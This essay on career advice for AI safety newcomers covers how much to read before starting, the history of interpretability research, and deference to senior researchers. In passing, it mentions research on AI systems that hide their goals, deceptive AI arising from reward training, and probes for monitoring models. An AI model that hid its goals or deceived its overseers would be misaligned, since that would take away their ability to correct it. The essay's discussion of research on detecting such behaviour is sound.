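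One recent graduate asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research agenda before learning any basics. Nanda suggested trying the basics first, and said a weekend on a small project would reveal more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading. He made an exception for people whose main concern was how a line of research would make AI safer, because experiments help less with that question. The graduate admitted to changing plans each time an article linked to another that recommended a different path.

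### The case for reading more

Wentworth wrote for people who want to choose their own agenda as independent researchers, especially in the study of agency. He tells them to skim the main existing approaches, then look closely at those closest to the direction they want to take. Much of this material is informal, and he describes some of it as vague gesturing at broad ideas.

Wentworth sees two uses for reading existing alignment work. Researchers who understand how other people think about the problem can explain their own work in terms those people will follow, which helps them get funding. They can also learn about known obstacles before running into them. Nearly all of this material is on LessWrong, so a reader can post a question or summary under an essay and often get a reply, which Wentworth says helps a lot.

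He expected people to argue about his reading list, and joked that the argument would at least show how much everyone disagreed. One reply came from a 50-year-old independent alignment researcher who had never read the Sequences, the long series of essays that many LessWrong members treat as background, and didn't plan to. This researcher advised people to read broadly and beyond the forum.

Wentworth also thinks researchers need a broad technical background, because new ideas tend to come from tools that others in the field lack. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. An idea that needs only programming, some machine learning and familiarity with the usual blogs has probably occurred to someone already. Knowing a combination of subjects helps more than knowing just one. Suppose one alignment researcher in twenty knows statistical mechanics well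 and one in twenty knows economics well. If knowing one subject doesn't affect the chance of knowing the other, only one in 400 knows both, and that person may be the only one able to notice a connection between them.

A rare combination of knowledge isn't necessarily useful. A commenter pointed out that fewer alignment researchers know geology than economics, although economics is probably more relevant to agency. Wentworth answered that people should start with an exercise in proposing alignment strategies and finding their flaws, then study whatever seems useful. They should expect to end up different enough from everyone else without trying, but branch out if they found themselves studying only machine learning.

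This makes Wentworth's advice closer to Nanda's than it first appears. Both would have newcomers choose what to study next based on the problem they are working on, though Wentworth's problems lead to a much wider range of subjects. He also assumes his readers already have roughly graduate-level technical skills, and he tells those with a broad background to "take a stab at the problem and see how it goes", without asking for three more years of coursework first.

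A reader without that background has a harder choice. One commenter, in the seventh year of a PhD, noted that doctoral programmes provide breadth mainly at the start and then train people to be narrow. The commenter thought only the first couple of years were good preparation for alignment, and was finishing a thesis unlikely to help with it. Another reader had found it much easier to study a subject in order to use it than just to study it, so their first project was a short talk summarising the field for beginners. They went on to have bad original ideas, then better ones, and had a grant application rejected before eventually getting a grant.

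The argument from rare tools is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly Wentworth's own experience. The case would be stronger if someone had checked whether researchers with unusual backgrounds produce more ideas that other people use.

### The case for stopping early

tsvibt suggests "not reading very much more", which is advice for someone who has already read a bit. He gives no number of posts or weeks. In his view, the field has failed to solve alignment and has also failed at the step before that, which is stating the important problems well and choosing between them. With no list of problems to find, looking for one is a waste of time. He has compressed some of the main challenges into an essay of his own, and he warns that even this probably won't be very useful to his readers.

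Wentworth agrees that people don't yet have the right way to frame the questions, but he thinks this is a reason to read more, because a researcher has to deal with colleagues who each frame them differently. tsvibt is thinking about how someone comes to understand the problem, while Wentworth is also thinking about how that person will explain their work and get paid for it.

tsvibt's argument shows that reading can't be enough. It doesn't show that the next essay is worthless, and he doesn't treat the literature that way himself. His builder/breaker exercise includes breaking proposals that other people have published, which requires reading them. He also complains that when researchers share what they have learned, others don't build on it, and that people who announce they are questioning everything are often avoiding a lesson someone is trying to teach them. His advice works best as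 a rule about purpose. A newcomer who opens another post hoping to be told what to work on should probably close it, but one who wants to find the flaw in a particular proposal should read that proposal carefully.

### Did interpretability researchers reinvent old results?

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Stephen Casper, then an MIT PhD student working on interpretability, wrote that he had often heard safety-minded interpretability researchers tell juniors to dive into projects and not focus much on the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces experience on projects, but thought this advice would leave people with blind spots. He had helped write a survey of interpretability research with 21 subsections, and the safety community had contributed a significant part of the work in only four of them.

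Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and the fronts of cars. Safety researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and use "superposition" for how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. According to Casper, academics had been studying much the same thing since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", and had developed ways to reduce it. In 2016 another group had already used "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how models represent words with several meanings. Chris Olah and colleagues popularized the newer vocabulary in 2020, but mentioned the entanglement literature only in passing and without a citation. Casper accepts that they seemed to know about it, and that a later paper from the same circle discussed it much more thoroughly.

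Casper makes a similar complaint about a 2022 method for detecting when a language model says something false. The method trains a classifier on the model's internal activity, using pairs of true and false statements. Its inventors called it contrast-consistent search, but Casper considers it a kind of probe and objects that they didn't engage with the large literature on probes. He calls these objections nitpicks.

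The third example is more a missed warning than a reinvention. To explain a network as an algorithm, a researcher first has to guess what the algorithm is. Casper thinks this guessing closely resembles program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs that meet a given requirement. Computer scientists have long known that program synthesis is very hard to scale. If the comparison holds, interpretability researchers could have learned from a textbook that methods that work on tiny examples would struggle on large models. One commenter thought the comparison might hold but was far from obvious, and said that calling this reinvention was much too strong.

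### Replies to Casper

Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that people don't see every consequence of what they know, so working something out again or describing it differently can teach them things that reading wouldn't. Casper agreed that this sometimes happens but didn't think it justified redundant work in these cases.

In a longer reply, one commenter argued that different groups study the same topic under different names all the time, often with good results, and that academics always grumble about missing citations. The commenter asked for an older paper that had made the same points with very similar experiments. Casper answered that the two vocabularies had confused and limited him, and that the entanglement researchers had produced useful methods for training more interpretable models while the safety community had not. His complaint is reasonable, but he didn't give the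 example the commenter had asked for.

Researchers may have read earlier work even if they don't cite it. One commenter suggested that causal scrubbing, a safety group's method for checking explanations of a network, overlapped with academic research on causal abstraction. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known that research well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. The omission may not have hurt the researchers, but a newcomer who learned the topic from their post wouldn't have discovered that the academic work existed.

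### Where the reading list starts

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how the two communities became separate. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from the dominant method of highlighting the pixels that affected a model's answer. The approach was new for image models. In 2021 his group turned to language models, which researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been dissecting since about 2016. These researchers had their own popular workshop by 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of that field.

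One of Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples is activation patching, the technique Nanda now asks every beginner to learn. In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, but two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that popular tutorials and guides, including some of Nanda's, often start their coverage of the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer could read everything on such a list and still not know that the earlier work existed. Telling them to read more wouldn't help unless someone also told them where to look.

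The history of probes shows what newcomers might miss if they read too little. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many poorly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from those of a trained model. A probe's success could therefore reveal more about its classifier than about the network. Researchers responded with better comparisons and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe say many of the same criticisms apply to newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts. A beginner might lose a few weeks reinventing probes, but not knowing about this flaw could make their main result meaningless.

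The older community complained in public, with one professor joking on social media that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again". According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This claim has some merit. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the discovery of induction heads, pairs of components that together continue a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier studies, which had described such components one at a time. They also say that NLP researchers were often unaware of the mechanistic work because, until mid-2023, most of it appeared on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops.

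The dates of the papers leave little doubt that people renamed some old ideas and misattributed others. Nobody has measured how much time this wasted. The examples do show that a beginner can't rely on a community's own papers to learn what exists outside it. They don't show that telling beginners to start early caused the problem, since most of the people involved were established researchers, some of whom knew the older work.

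### What has changed since

The two communities have moved closer together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers often speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and that mechanistic researchers now submit more work to general machine learning conferences, though not to specialised NLP ones. Potts (2025) reports in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire jointly organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers for August 2025. The causal scrubbing team had forgotten to cite work on causal abstraction by Potts and other academics. Casper and Nanda have also co-written a large review of the field's open problems with several academics. Nanda recommends it to beginners but warns that its authors disagree with each other.

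Nanda's advice has changed too. In his 2025 guide, he calls accidentally reinventing existing work a common mistake in mechanistic interpretability, and says people have much less excuse for it now that language models can search the literature for them. He also reports that linear probes turned out to be a very competitive way to monitor AI systems cheaply, for example to catch users who are trying to make biological weapons. He finds it a little embarrassing that such a helpful technique is about ten years old.

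Casper also complained in his sequence that mechanistic researchers studied toy problems and produced few tools an engineer would use. Nanda has since moved closer to this view, whether or not Casper influenced him. In 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had come to see mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many for AI safety. This makes outside reading more important, because a method that has to be useful must also beat the methods people already use.

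### How long to search before a project

A literature search is more worthwhile for a longer project. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has already published the main result, and that a day's search, about 8 hours, would find the paper three times out of four. For a three-month project of 480 hours, the search saves 0.1 × 0.75 × 480 = 36 hours on average. For a three-day project of 24 hours, it saves less than 2 hours. With these invented numbers, the search saves more time than it takes if the project is longer than about 107 hours, or a little under three weeks.

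The calculation treats a duplicated project as a total loss, although a beginner learns something from it. It also leaves out other benefits of searching, such as finding out about the flaw in probes. Still, it fits Nanda's plan fairly well. Beginners can skip the search when a project is throwaway and do one before committing to a longer project.

Searches are less reliable when fields use different words for the same idea. Someone who searches for "superposition" may never see the papers on entanglement. Describing the idea to a language model in plain words and asking what other fields call it should help, as should asking someone from the other field.

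### What the advisers still dispute

None of these advisers wants a technically capable newcomer to spend months reading before a first attempt, though none suggests ignoring earlier work. Nanda allows one month, Wentworth tells people with the right background to try the problem, tsvibt wants them to start breaking proposals, and Casper calls project experience irreplaceable.

Nanda and Wentworth disagree more about other disciplines. Nanda tells beginners to skip most maths outside his short list, while Wentworth thinks a researcher's best ideas are likely to come from unusual knowledge. This is partly because they work in different fields. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour of an existing model can make a lot of progress with linear algebra, but nobody knows which branch of science will explain agency. The disagreement matters most to someone who hasn't yet chosen between the two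 kinds of work, because a year spent on statistical mechanics would be reasonable preparation for one but mostly unnecessary for the other.

Casper and Nanda disagree about timing. Casper objects to any advice for juniors that doesn't stress research from outside their own community, while Nanda says they can ignore novelty until they have finished a few small projects. Nanda's order seems better for learning to run experiments. But habits form early, and a newcomer who spends the first three months only on one community's tutorials may not realise later that there is anything else to look for. One compromise is to spend an afternoon in the first month reading a survey written by people outside that community.

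The dispute between Wentworth and tsvibt is harder to settle because it concerns how reading affects a person's judgement. Wentworth expects newcomers who read other people's arguments to become better at forming their own, while tsvibt worries that they will absorb other people's assumptions without noticing. A beginner who reads forty posts by researchers who share a mistaken assumption could become better informed and also less likely to question that assumption.

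## Should a newcomer defer to senior researchers or form independent views?

A newcomer can defer to a senior researcher on what AI systems will do, which problem to work on, or how to run a project, without deferring on all three. Suppose a senior researcher says that advanced AI systems will probably learn to hide their goals, that detecting hidden goals is the most valuable problem to work on, and that it's best to try a method on 20 examples before running it on 2,000. The newcomer could reasonably start with 20 examples while doubting that AI systems will hide anything.

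Most advisers recommend different amounts of deference for each.

| Adviser | Whether a claim is true | Which problem to work on | How to run a project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shevlane | Be humble about your own views | Ask senior people to rank your ideas | Show people drafts and change course quickly |
| Nanda, in 2022 | Defer on big decisions, but know what you think yourself | Join an agenda that suits you, partly on trust if necessary | Borrow a mentor's way of thinking and build on it |
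| Wentworth | Know the main views well enough to disagree with them | Decide for yourself | Choose your own tools and explain why |
| tsvibt | Say when you're deferring, and gradually check | Question the assumptions behind your choice early | Mentors should give general tips, not instructions |

Nanda suggests asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world and whether they would know if they were wrong. Mathematicians find out whether their proofs work, so he is less comfortable disagreeing with them than with moral philosophers. By this test, senior empirical researchers deserve the most trust on how to run a project, since they have seen many experiments fail and often learned why. They deserve less trust on which problem matters most, because the answer may not become clear until AI is much more capable.

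### Borrowing a mentor's judgement

Few advisers object to newcomers deferring to senior researchers on how to run a project. Nanda thinks the point of a mentor is to lend a junior researcher a framework for making many small decisions. When he joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, one of his top priorities was to absorb as many of Olah's frameworks as he could. He asks a lot of questions, then summarises the answers in his own words and asks what he has missed, which quickly exposes anything he has only pretended to understand.

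tsvibt wants mentors to be less specific when they work with people on the hardest conceptual problems. He recommends firm but very abstract advice, like that of a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied moves instead of pointing to the next foothold. The newcomer needs to invent new ways of thinking, and detailed instructions would get in the way. He also warns mentors against naming a person to trust on a key question, because the newcomer will learn that such questions are for deferring on.

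This makes sense given the kinds of research they have in mind. An interpretability mentor has probably seen a beginner's bug before and can explain the fix. But nobody has solved the problems tsvibt is talking about, so a mentor's detailed instructions would be guesses.

Some newcomers have no mentor. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo says that people occasionally do great work without one, but that anyone who tries should focus on research with fast feedback loops. Experiments can then reveal some of the mistakes a mentor would have caught, whereas a conceptual researcher working alone has neither check.

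### Ten ideas for someone senior to rank

Advisers disagree most about choosing a problem. Shevlane wrote his essay near the end of a PhD in AI governance, after about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute. He tells early-stage researchers to act like startup founders, who expect most of their ideas to be bad, test cheap versions on customers and change direction when nobody is interested. For a researcher, the customers are other researchers. He estimates that 80–100% of a beginner's project ideas are bad and says the beginner won't be able to tell.

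His main remedy is to write down at least ten ideas and ask someone more senior to rank the best few. People who hear only one idea tend to respond with polite interest, which is hard to learn anything from. He also recommends extending a line of work that others have started. He thinks beginners are probably too inexperienced to find something everyone has missed, though they are often tempted to look for it.

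Shevlane recommends deferring less as one gains experience, and he gives examples from his own career. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he spent a day collecting AI researchers' tweets about it. His colleagues were surprisingly excited, and he later made GPT-2 a case study in his PhD. His most successful paper grew out of an argument he mentioned casually in a meeting, where a colleague called it interesting and original. He persisted with a later paper despite a lukewarm response, and people became enthusiastic once they saw a draft. By then, he says, he had enough experience to trust his own ideas a little more.

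In all of these cases, Shevlane judged an idea largely by whether his colleagues were excited about it. One commenter objected that this is a formula for getting senior researchers' attention, and that the best early-career work in AI safety seems to come from curiosity, first-principles reasoning and ignoring authority. Another commenter defended Shevlane, guessing that over 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad ideas in his sense. This commenter said that they don't know the existing work, misunderstand the field's goals or lack hands-on experience, and predicted that over 80% of people who had finished the PhD would say in a survey that their first ideas were significantly worse than their later ones.

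Even if the survey found this, it might not show that their judgement had improved. The critic gave the example of physics, where for decades many young researchers wondered what quantum mechanics really meant, and their elders told them to leave such questions alone and calculate. They learned to enjoy difficult calculations and look down on their old questions, which the critic suspects delayed the foundations of quantum computing. In the fourth year of their PhDs, a large fraction would have said their taste had improved. The defender agreed that people shouldn't defer when no relevant experts exist, but would still consider spending a couple of years on unrelated research before returning to the question.

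Someone else in the discussion recalled Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, giving beginners the opposite advice: people with good intuitions should trust them, and people with bad ones won't become good researchers anyway. That argument assumes intuitions can't improve. If beginners have bad ideas mainly because they lack knowledge, they could defer for a few years and then rely on much better intuitions.

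Shevlane's advice now reaches people well outside his old institute. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, made his essay the only main reading in a course unit called *Rapidly testing your project*. Many online students probably don't have a senior colleague who will rank ten ideas for them.

### Wentworth's case for choosing differently

Wentworth thinks alignment needs people who aren't committed to its senior researchers' strategies. He believes the field still lacks the right way to frame its questions. If so, a newcomer who extends an existing agenda may be doing careful work on something the field will have to replace. He wants people to understand the whole problem well enough to identify the key parts themselves.

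He tells them to start with the Hamming questions, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming:

- What are the most important problems in your field?
- How are you going to solve them?

A newcomer's plan has to address the problem they describe. For example, they might say that nobody can define what it means for an AI to have a goal, and that they plan to adapt the methods biologists use to work out what an organ is for. Someone who doubted that biology would help could still see how the project would matter if it worked. If the newcomer's only reason for studying goals were that the topic is interesting, the connection to alignment would be missing.

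Wentworth guesses that a large majority of people who can answer both questions clearly get funded, though he says there are other ways to succeed. He once compared notes with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but to mostly agree on which ones to fund. Each would support a project based on a view he thought was probably wrong, as long as the view was plausible. Money was abundant at the time, so this may not hold when funders have to be choosier. But it suggests that newcomers could disagree with senior people and still get funded if they had thought their position through.

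Choosing independently takes judgement, and a beginner may not know whether they have it. One commenter suggested skimming several research agendas and asking which looks most promising and which you could contribute to. If they all look the same, independent research is probably a bad fit. Another reader planned to spend eight weeks trying to solve alignment before applying for a grant. Wentworth thought 12 to 16 weeks was more realistic, and said writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results.

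A third commenter worried that people working alone take longer to develop good intuitions. The commenter recommended finding a supervisor outside alignment whose methods seemed useful. They also thought researchers should try to give the field a paradigm by solving concrete technical problems.

Shevlane and Wentworth could both be right, because Shevlane is mostly asking what works for a beginner, and Wentworth is also asking what the field lacks. If 19 of 20 independent newcomers achieve nothing and the twentieth finds a much better way to frame the problem, the field may have gained a lot, even though most of the newcomers would have been better off following Shevlane's advice. Researchers have built formal models of what a community gains from dissent, but a newcomer also has to think about their own career.

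### Acting on a view that is probably wrong

Newcomers can have a good reason to try their own plan even if they believe senior people are more likely to be right. In a forum discussion of *ingroup deference*, a commenter argued that people who defy a consensus are more likely to be wrong but create more value if they are right. In their example, someone thinks a new plan has a 90% chance of working and would earn $1,000 if it did, while experts think it has a 10% chance and would earn $100.

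If this person gives both views equal weight, they might average the chances to get 50%, average the payoffs to get $550, and conclude that the plan is worth 0.5 × $550 = $275. But this ignores the fact that the high chance and the high payoff go together. The correct method is to work out what the plan is worth on each view, then average the results:

- If the person is right: 0.9 × $1,000 = $900
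- If the experts are right: 0.1 × $100 = $10
- Average: $455

If the plan costs $300 to try, the incorrect method would lead the person to drop it, although it's worth trying.

Most beginners should give their own view less weight than the experts'. If they put 10% weight on their own view and 90% on the experts', the plan is worth 0.1 × $900 + 0.9 × $10 = $99. The incorrect method gives about $34, and both figures are less than $300. The argument therefore helps beginners only if their own judgement deserves a fair amount of weight, which Shevlane doubts.

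Nanda reaches a similar conclusion about joining someone else's agenda. He imagines ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things, and a newcomer who gives each a 10% chance of being right. Nanda expects the newcomer to get much more done by picking one researcher at random and fully adopting that person's view than by trying to act on all ten views at once. The newcomer would act as if the view were true while knowing it probably isn't.

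### The pressure to have an inside view

When Nanda was entering the field, people told him to form an inside view. He wrote in 2022 that he took this to mean he had to work out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and which research directions were useful before taking a permanent research job. He also thought it was low-status to work on something just because smart people endorsed it. Experienced researchers disagreed about these questions, so the task seemed basically impossible, and his anxiety about it almost made him give up on the field.

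It helped Nanda to find out that he could try the work without committing to it. After graduating, he took a year out and did three internships, in mathematical safety work, fairness and bias in machine learning, and interpretability. He knew he could still go into finance afterwards. A researcher at OpenAI told him they had started without clear views and formed them gradually on the job. Nanda then joined Anthropic without being sure it was his best option. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still very confused about some questions and deferring on others, but he didn't think this was holding him back much.

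He considers four reasons to form an inside view:

- **Accuracy.** He doesn't find this very convincing, because it's easy to find people who are smarter and have thought about a question for longer, and to average their opinions.
- **The community's thinking.** Independent people notice mistakes that others miss, but he wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on this.
- **Motivation.** This matters most to him, since he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in.
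- **Research quality.** Researchers need a sense of what is going on in their problem to make good decisions every day. They can have this without knowing whether the whole agenda will make AI safer.

One reader thought Nanda undervalued the benefit to the community when people form their own views. The reader said that the arguments for the long-term importance of AGI safety had been underdeveloped about two years earlier, and had improved a lot because more people published their own views. Nanda, who like the reader was not very confident, answered that this benefit might be small when divided among everyone who had tried, and that those least keen to form views were probably the least likely to produce an important one.

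Nanda still encourages people to think for themselves. One of his exercises is to spend an hour writing the case for working on AI safety and attacking anything that seems weak. He suggests spending perhaps 10% of one's time on such high-level questions in the long run, and more before a big career decision. He also says that assistants, engineers and operations staff can do excellent work without an inside view.

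His later career fits this advice. He joined an interpretability team partly on trust, and after years of research he concluded that fully explaining neural networks was basically doomed. He might not have reached that view any sooner by thinking about it before he started. But he had several job offers and a safe alternative in finance, and a newcomer with neither would be taking a bigger risk.

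### Marking the unproved steps

Someone who acts partly on trust can still keep track of which claims they are trusting. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, draws on the difference between a proof and a proof sketch. He was first convinced of AI safety by a short argument that superintelligence would be a big deal, that nobody knew how to choose a good goal for one, and that it might therefore be valuable to find out. He later noticed that the argument took several things for granted, including that people could do useful technical work before knowing how anyone would build AGI. He still accepts the conclusion, but thinks he should have realised that he only had a sketch.

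Mathematicians who use the proof-checking program Lean can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved. Lean then treats the step as true and checks whether the rest of the proof works. Shlegeris recommends doing the same with arguments about what to work on. A newcomer's case for a project might look like this:

1. Advanced AI systems may learn to hide their goals. (Sorry: my mentor thinks so.)
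2. A system that hides its goals will show signs of it in its internal activity. (Sorry: two papers suggest this.)
3. A simple classifier can find those signs in a small model. (Checked: I ran it last week.)
4. The classifier will also work on a much larger model. (Sorry: nobody has tried.)

The newcomer can continue the project without resolving any of the sorrys. But if the mentor changes their mind about the first step, the newcomer will know that their own reasons have changed too. People who don't know where the gaps are may repeat an argument where it doesn't apply, or fail to recognize a good objection. Real arguments are often less tidy than this list, and Shlegeris usually prefers to weigh many small considerations instead of relying on one long chain.

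He describes two unhealthy cultures. In one, people are embarrassed to say they don't follow an argument, so nobody finds its flaws. In the other, people look down on anyone who believes something because they trust the person who said it. The message that made Nanda anxious is an example of the second.

Shlegeris, writing for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), said that those with more experience in the movement generally have better opinions about its central questions. Ngo replied that experienced members would have worse opinions on anything the whole movement was wrong about, and that nobody inside would notice because they would all share the mistake. He suggested considering experts outside the movement too. An alignment newcomer could miss a shared mistake in the same way after consulting ten senior researchers who all learned the subject from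 each other.

### Undoing deference gradually

tsvibt takes a position between deferring and starting from scratch. He tells newcomers to assume that they are already deferring on many important questions, which is normal and necessary but will probably keep them from contributing much to the hardest problems. They should find out where they are deferring and gradually start to investigate for themselves. He is most concerned about the background beliefs that determine what a person studies.

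He also warns against questioning only the assumption that's easiest to question. Asking what alignment is, or whose values an AI should be aligned to, raises an important issue but isn't nearly enough.

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), tsvibt describes several problems with deferring. People who copy a conclusion don't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't tell which new evidence should change their minds. People who plan to defer also have less reason to look for evidence. And a group can count the same evidence several times. Nanda gives an example in which he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a bit sceptical of Alice, but he sees that she and Nanda both believe the problem matters, so he works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three people who agree, though only Alice had a reason of her own.

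One commenter replied that relying on other people's beliefs saves a lot of effort and is probably more accurate, as long as those people are mainstream thinkers and not contrarians. This advice was awkward for alignment newcomers in 2022, when Nanda noted that the vast majority of the world thought AI safety was nonsense. Someone who always deferred to the mainstream might never have entered the field.

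tsvibt agrees that nobody can investigate everything. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he suggests ways to make deference less harmful:

- **Notice it.** People may be deferring if they can't think of the arguments for a belief, or if they feel nervous about saying the opposite.
- **Say so, and name the source.** Listeners can then check that person's reasons and avoid counting them twice.
- **Separate your own contribution.** Someone might say that the experts whose writing makes sense to them think alignment is hard, but that they haven't tried it themselves.
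- **Know what would end your trust.** A newcomer who can't assess a technical claim may still notice that its source keeps making arguments that turn out to be wrong.
- **Limit the doubt.** People can question an idea more freely if they decide in advance which parts of their lives they will leave alone.

A newcomer could apply the last suggestion by working on an agenda as usual for most of the week and spending Friday afternoons questioning whether that agenda would help with much more capable AI.

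tsvibt wishes he had been more open about his own deference. When people asked him in about 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should make choices, he gave a long explanation of how it would help with alignment. He now thinks he should have said that it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI risk, worked on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew maths. He believes that widespread deference to Yudkowsky was one reason people put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. The alignment researcher Alex Turner also came to think he had deferred too much.

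One critic asked why people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk hadn't become experts on the strategic questions first. tsvibt answered that each of those questions could take a whole career, and that a young person couldn't master them all before choosing what to do. This is a good reason to defer at first, but it doesn't explain why some people never stop deferring.

He has also found it hard to teach his approach. At workshops, he saw many newcomers asking established researchers what was important and what they should work on. He tried to show them that they were "downloading a consensus", but never worked out how.

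### Refine: a programme for new approaches

In 2022, Adam Shimi ran the Refine incubator at the alignment company Conjecture, hoping to produce researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) sets out his reasoning. He thought newcomers who learn alignment from an established researcher also pick up that person's basic way of seeing the problem. They may later reject the mentor's conclusions but still find it hard to imagine a very different approach. People who learned alone avoided this but got almost no feedback.

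Refine ran from August to October and paid its five participants a stipend. None of them was British or American. Two already had close contact with alignment research, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they repeatedly came up with an idea, discussed its assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and then either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. He acted as a generalist mentor, hoping to give useful criticism without steering them towards an agenda of his own.

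Shimi reported the results in *What I Learned Running Refine* that November:

| Participants | What they were doing afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | Pursuing their own research ideas, which weren't radically different from established approaches |
| 1 | Still developing a research idea |
| 1 | Working on a neglected opportunity to help the field grow |
| 1 | Planning to learn more before working directly on alignment |

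He scored this as zero out of five and said that the pilot had failed by its original standard, but he was happy with much of the rest. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he also received negative feedback.

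Shimi blamed much of the failure on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and the LessWrong community, so the applicants were similar in many ways, and he had little chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought the participants would have benefited from more structure. If he ran the programme again, he would begin with a broad survey of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment. The programme was meant to encourage independence, but participants apparently needed to be taught more of other people's ideas. This fits tsvibt's advice to learn from earlier researchers while continuing to doubt their assumptions.

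The score is weak evidence about whether independent newcomers can find new approaches. If each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would still fail 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With a 30% chance each, that falls to about 17%. The result is some evidence against a high chance of success, but it can't distinguish a small chance from none. One person who later discussed the programme with Shimi thought it was more successful than he did, arguing that even a well-run programme would rarely produce a completely new direction and that three months was too short.

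Shimi also came to doubt Refine's goal of training people to find new directions. He felt this left the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. He had his own ideas about that question and decided to work on them instead, so he planned no second cohort. Refine therefore never recruited more widely, which might have shown what people from outside the field's usual circles could contribute.

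## Why do experienced researchers give opposite advice?

Adam Shimi set up Refine to keep newcomers from absorbing established views of alignment, then decided that the newcomers should have started with a broad survey of those views. His own advice changed within a few months, so it isn't surprising that different advisers disagree. Five causes account for much of the conflict. Advisers work on problems that give feedback at different speeds, disagree about how hard alignment is and how much time is left, write at different times, and generalise from their own careers. They also differ in whether they are trying to help the newcomer or the field.

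### Fast and slow feedback

In 2022, Lawrence Chan told newcomers to test their ideas as soon as possible. One reader very strongly agreed for mechanistic interpretability and pure maths, the only two fields they felt qualified to speak about, and thought the advice was probably true of machine learning and life in general too. Advisers don't often state the limits of their experience this clearly, so a beginner whose ideas take a long time to test may follow advice that came from work where testing was quick.

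In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and seven colleagues accept that some research, such as developing new designs for neural networks, has inherently longer feedback loops, and that people doing it need more than his team's usual two weeks.

The team also found that researchers can get a steady supply of results and learn very little from them. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tools that split a network's activity into separate concepts. It could measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activity and try to improve the score, but it didn't know what a better score meant. Perfect accuracy was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. He learned more once the team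 started testing what autoencoders were good for. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from an autoencoder would work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't.

Advisers with fast feedback also have more results to check their advice against. Over five years, a team that reviews its direction every two weeks decides about 130 times whether to continue, while someone who spends two years on each question decides two or three times. The slower researcher may still have excellent judgement.

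In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March describes a similar imbalance in organisations. He distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of what already works. Exploitation gives quicker and clearer results, so organisations get better at it sooner, which gives them another reason to keep doing it. A research field could likewise collect plenty of well-tested advice about fast work and very little about slow work, even if the slow work mattered just as much.

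### How hard alignment is and how long remains

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he found catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to work on, but that no argument had convinced him it would happen by default. He would expect models to learn to grab short-term reward, because companies were training them on tasks lasting a week at most. This was his reply to the common worry that training by reward will accidentally produce a deceptive AI with long-term ambitions. He also expected to see problems coming, and thought researchers could already practise on hard ones, such as supervising systems more capable than people.

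His research method follows from these beliefs. Researchers using it look at what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong with the next few models over perhaps a year, and fix those problems with fairly normal machine learning. tsvibt thinks alignment is much harder than that and would expect this work to miss the most important problems.

Researchers' advice also depends on how much time they think they have. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead, partly because researchers wouldn't achieve it before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI. He might have given different advice if he thought they had fifty years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticising his team's new approach, concedes that slow work is hard to defend when people expect advanced AI soon.

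A short deadline is a reason to favour quick experiments if you think they can make advanced AI much safer. But someone who thinks only a deep theory will work may conclude from the same deadline that technical research won't succeed in time. That is one reason to put more effort into persuading people not to build AGI, as tsvibt now wishes the field had done.

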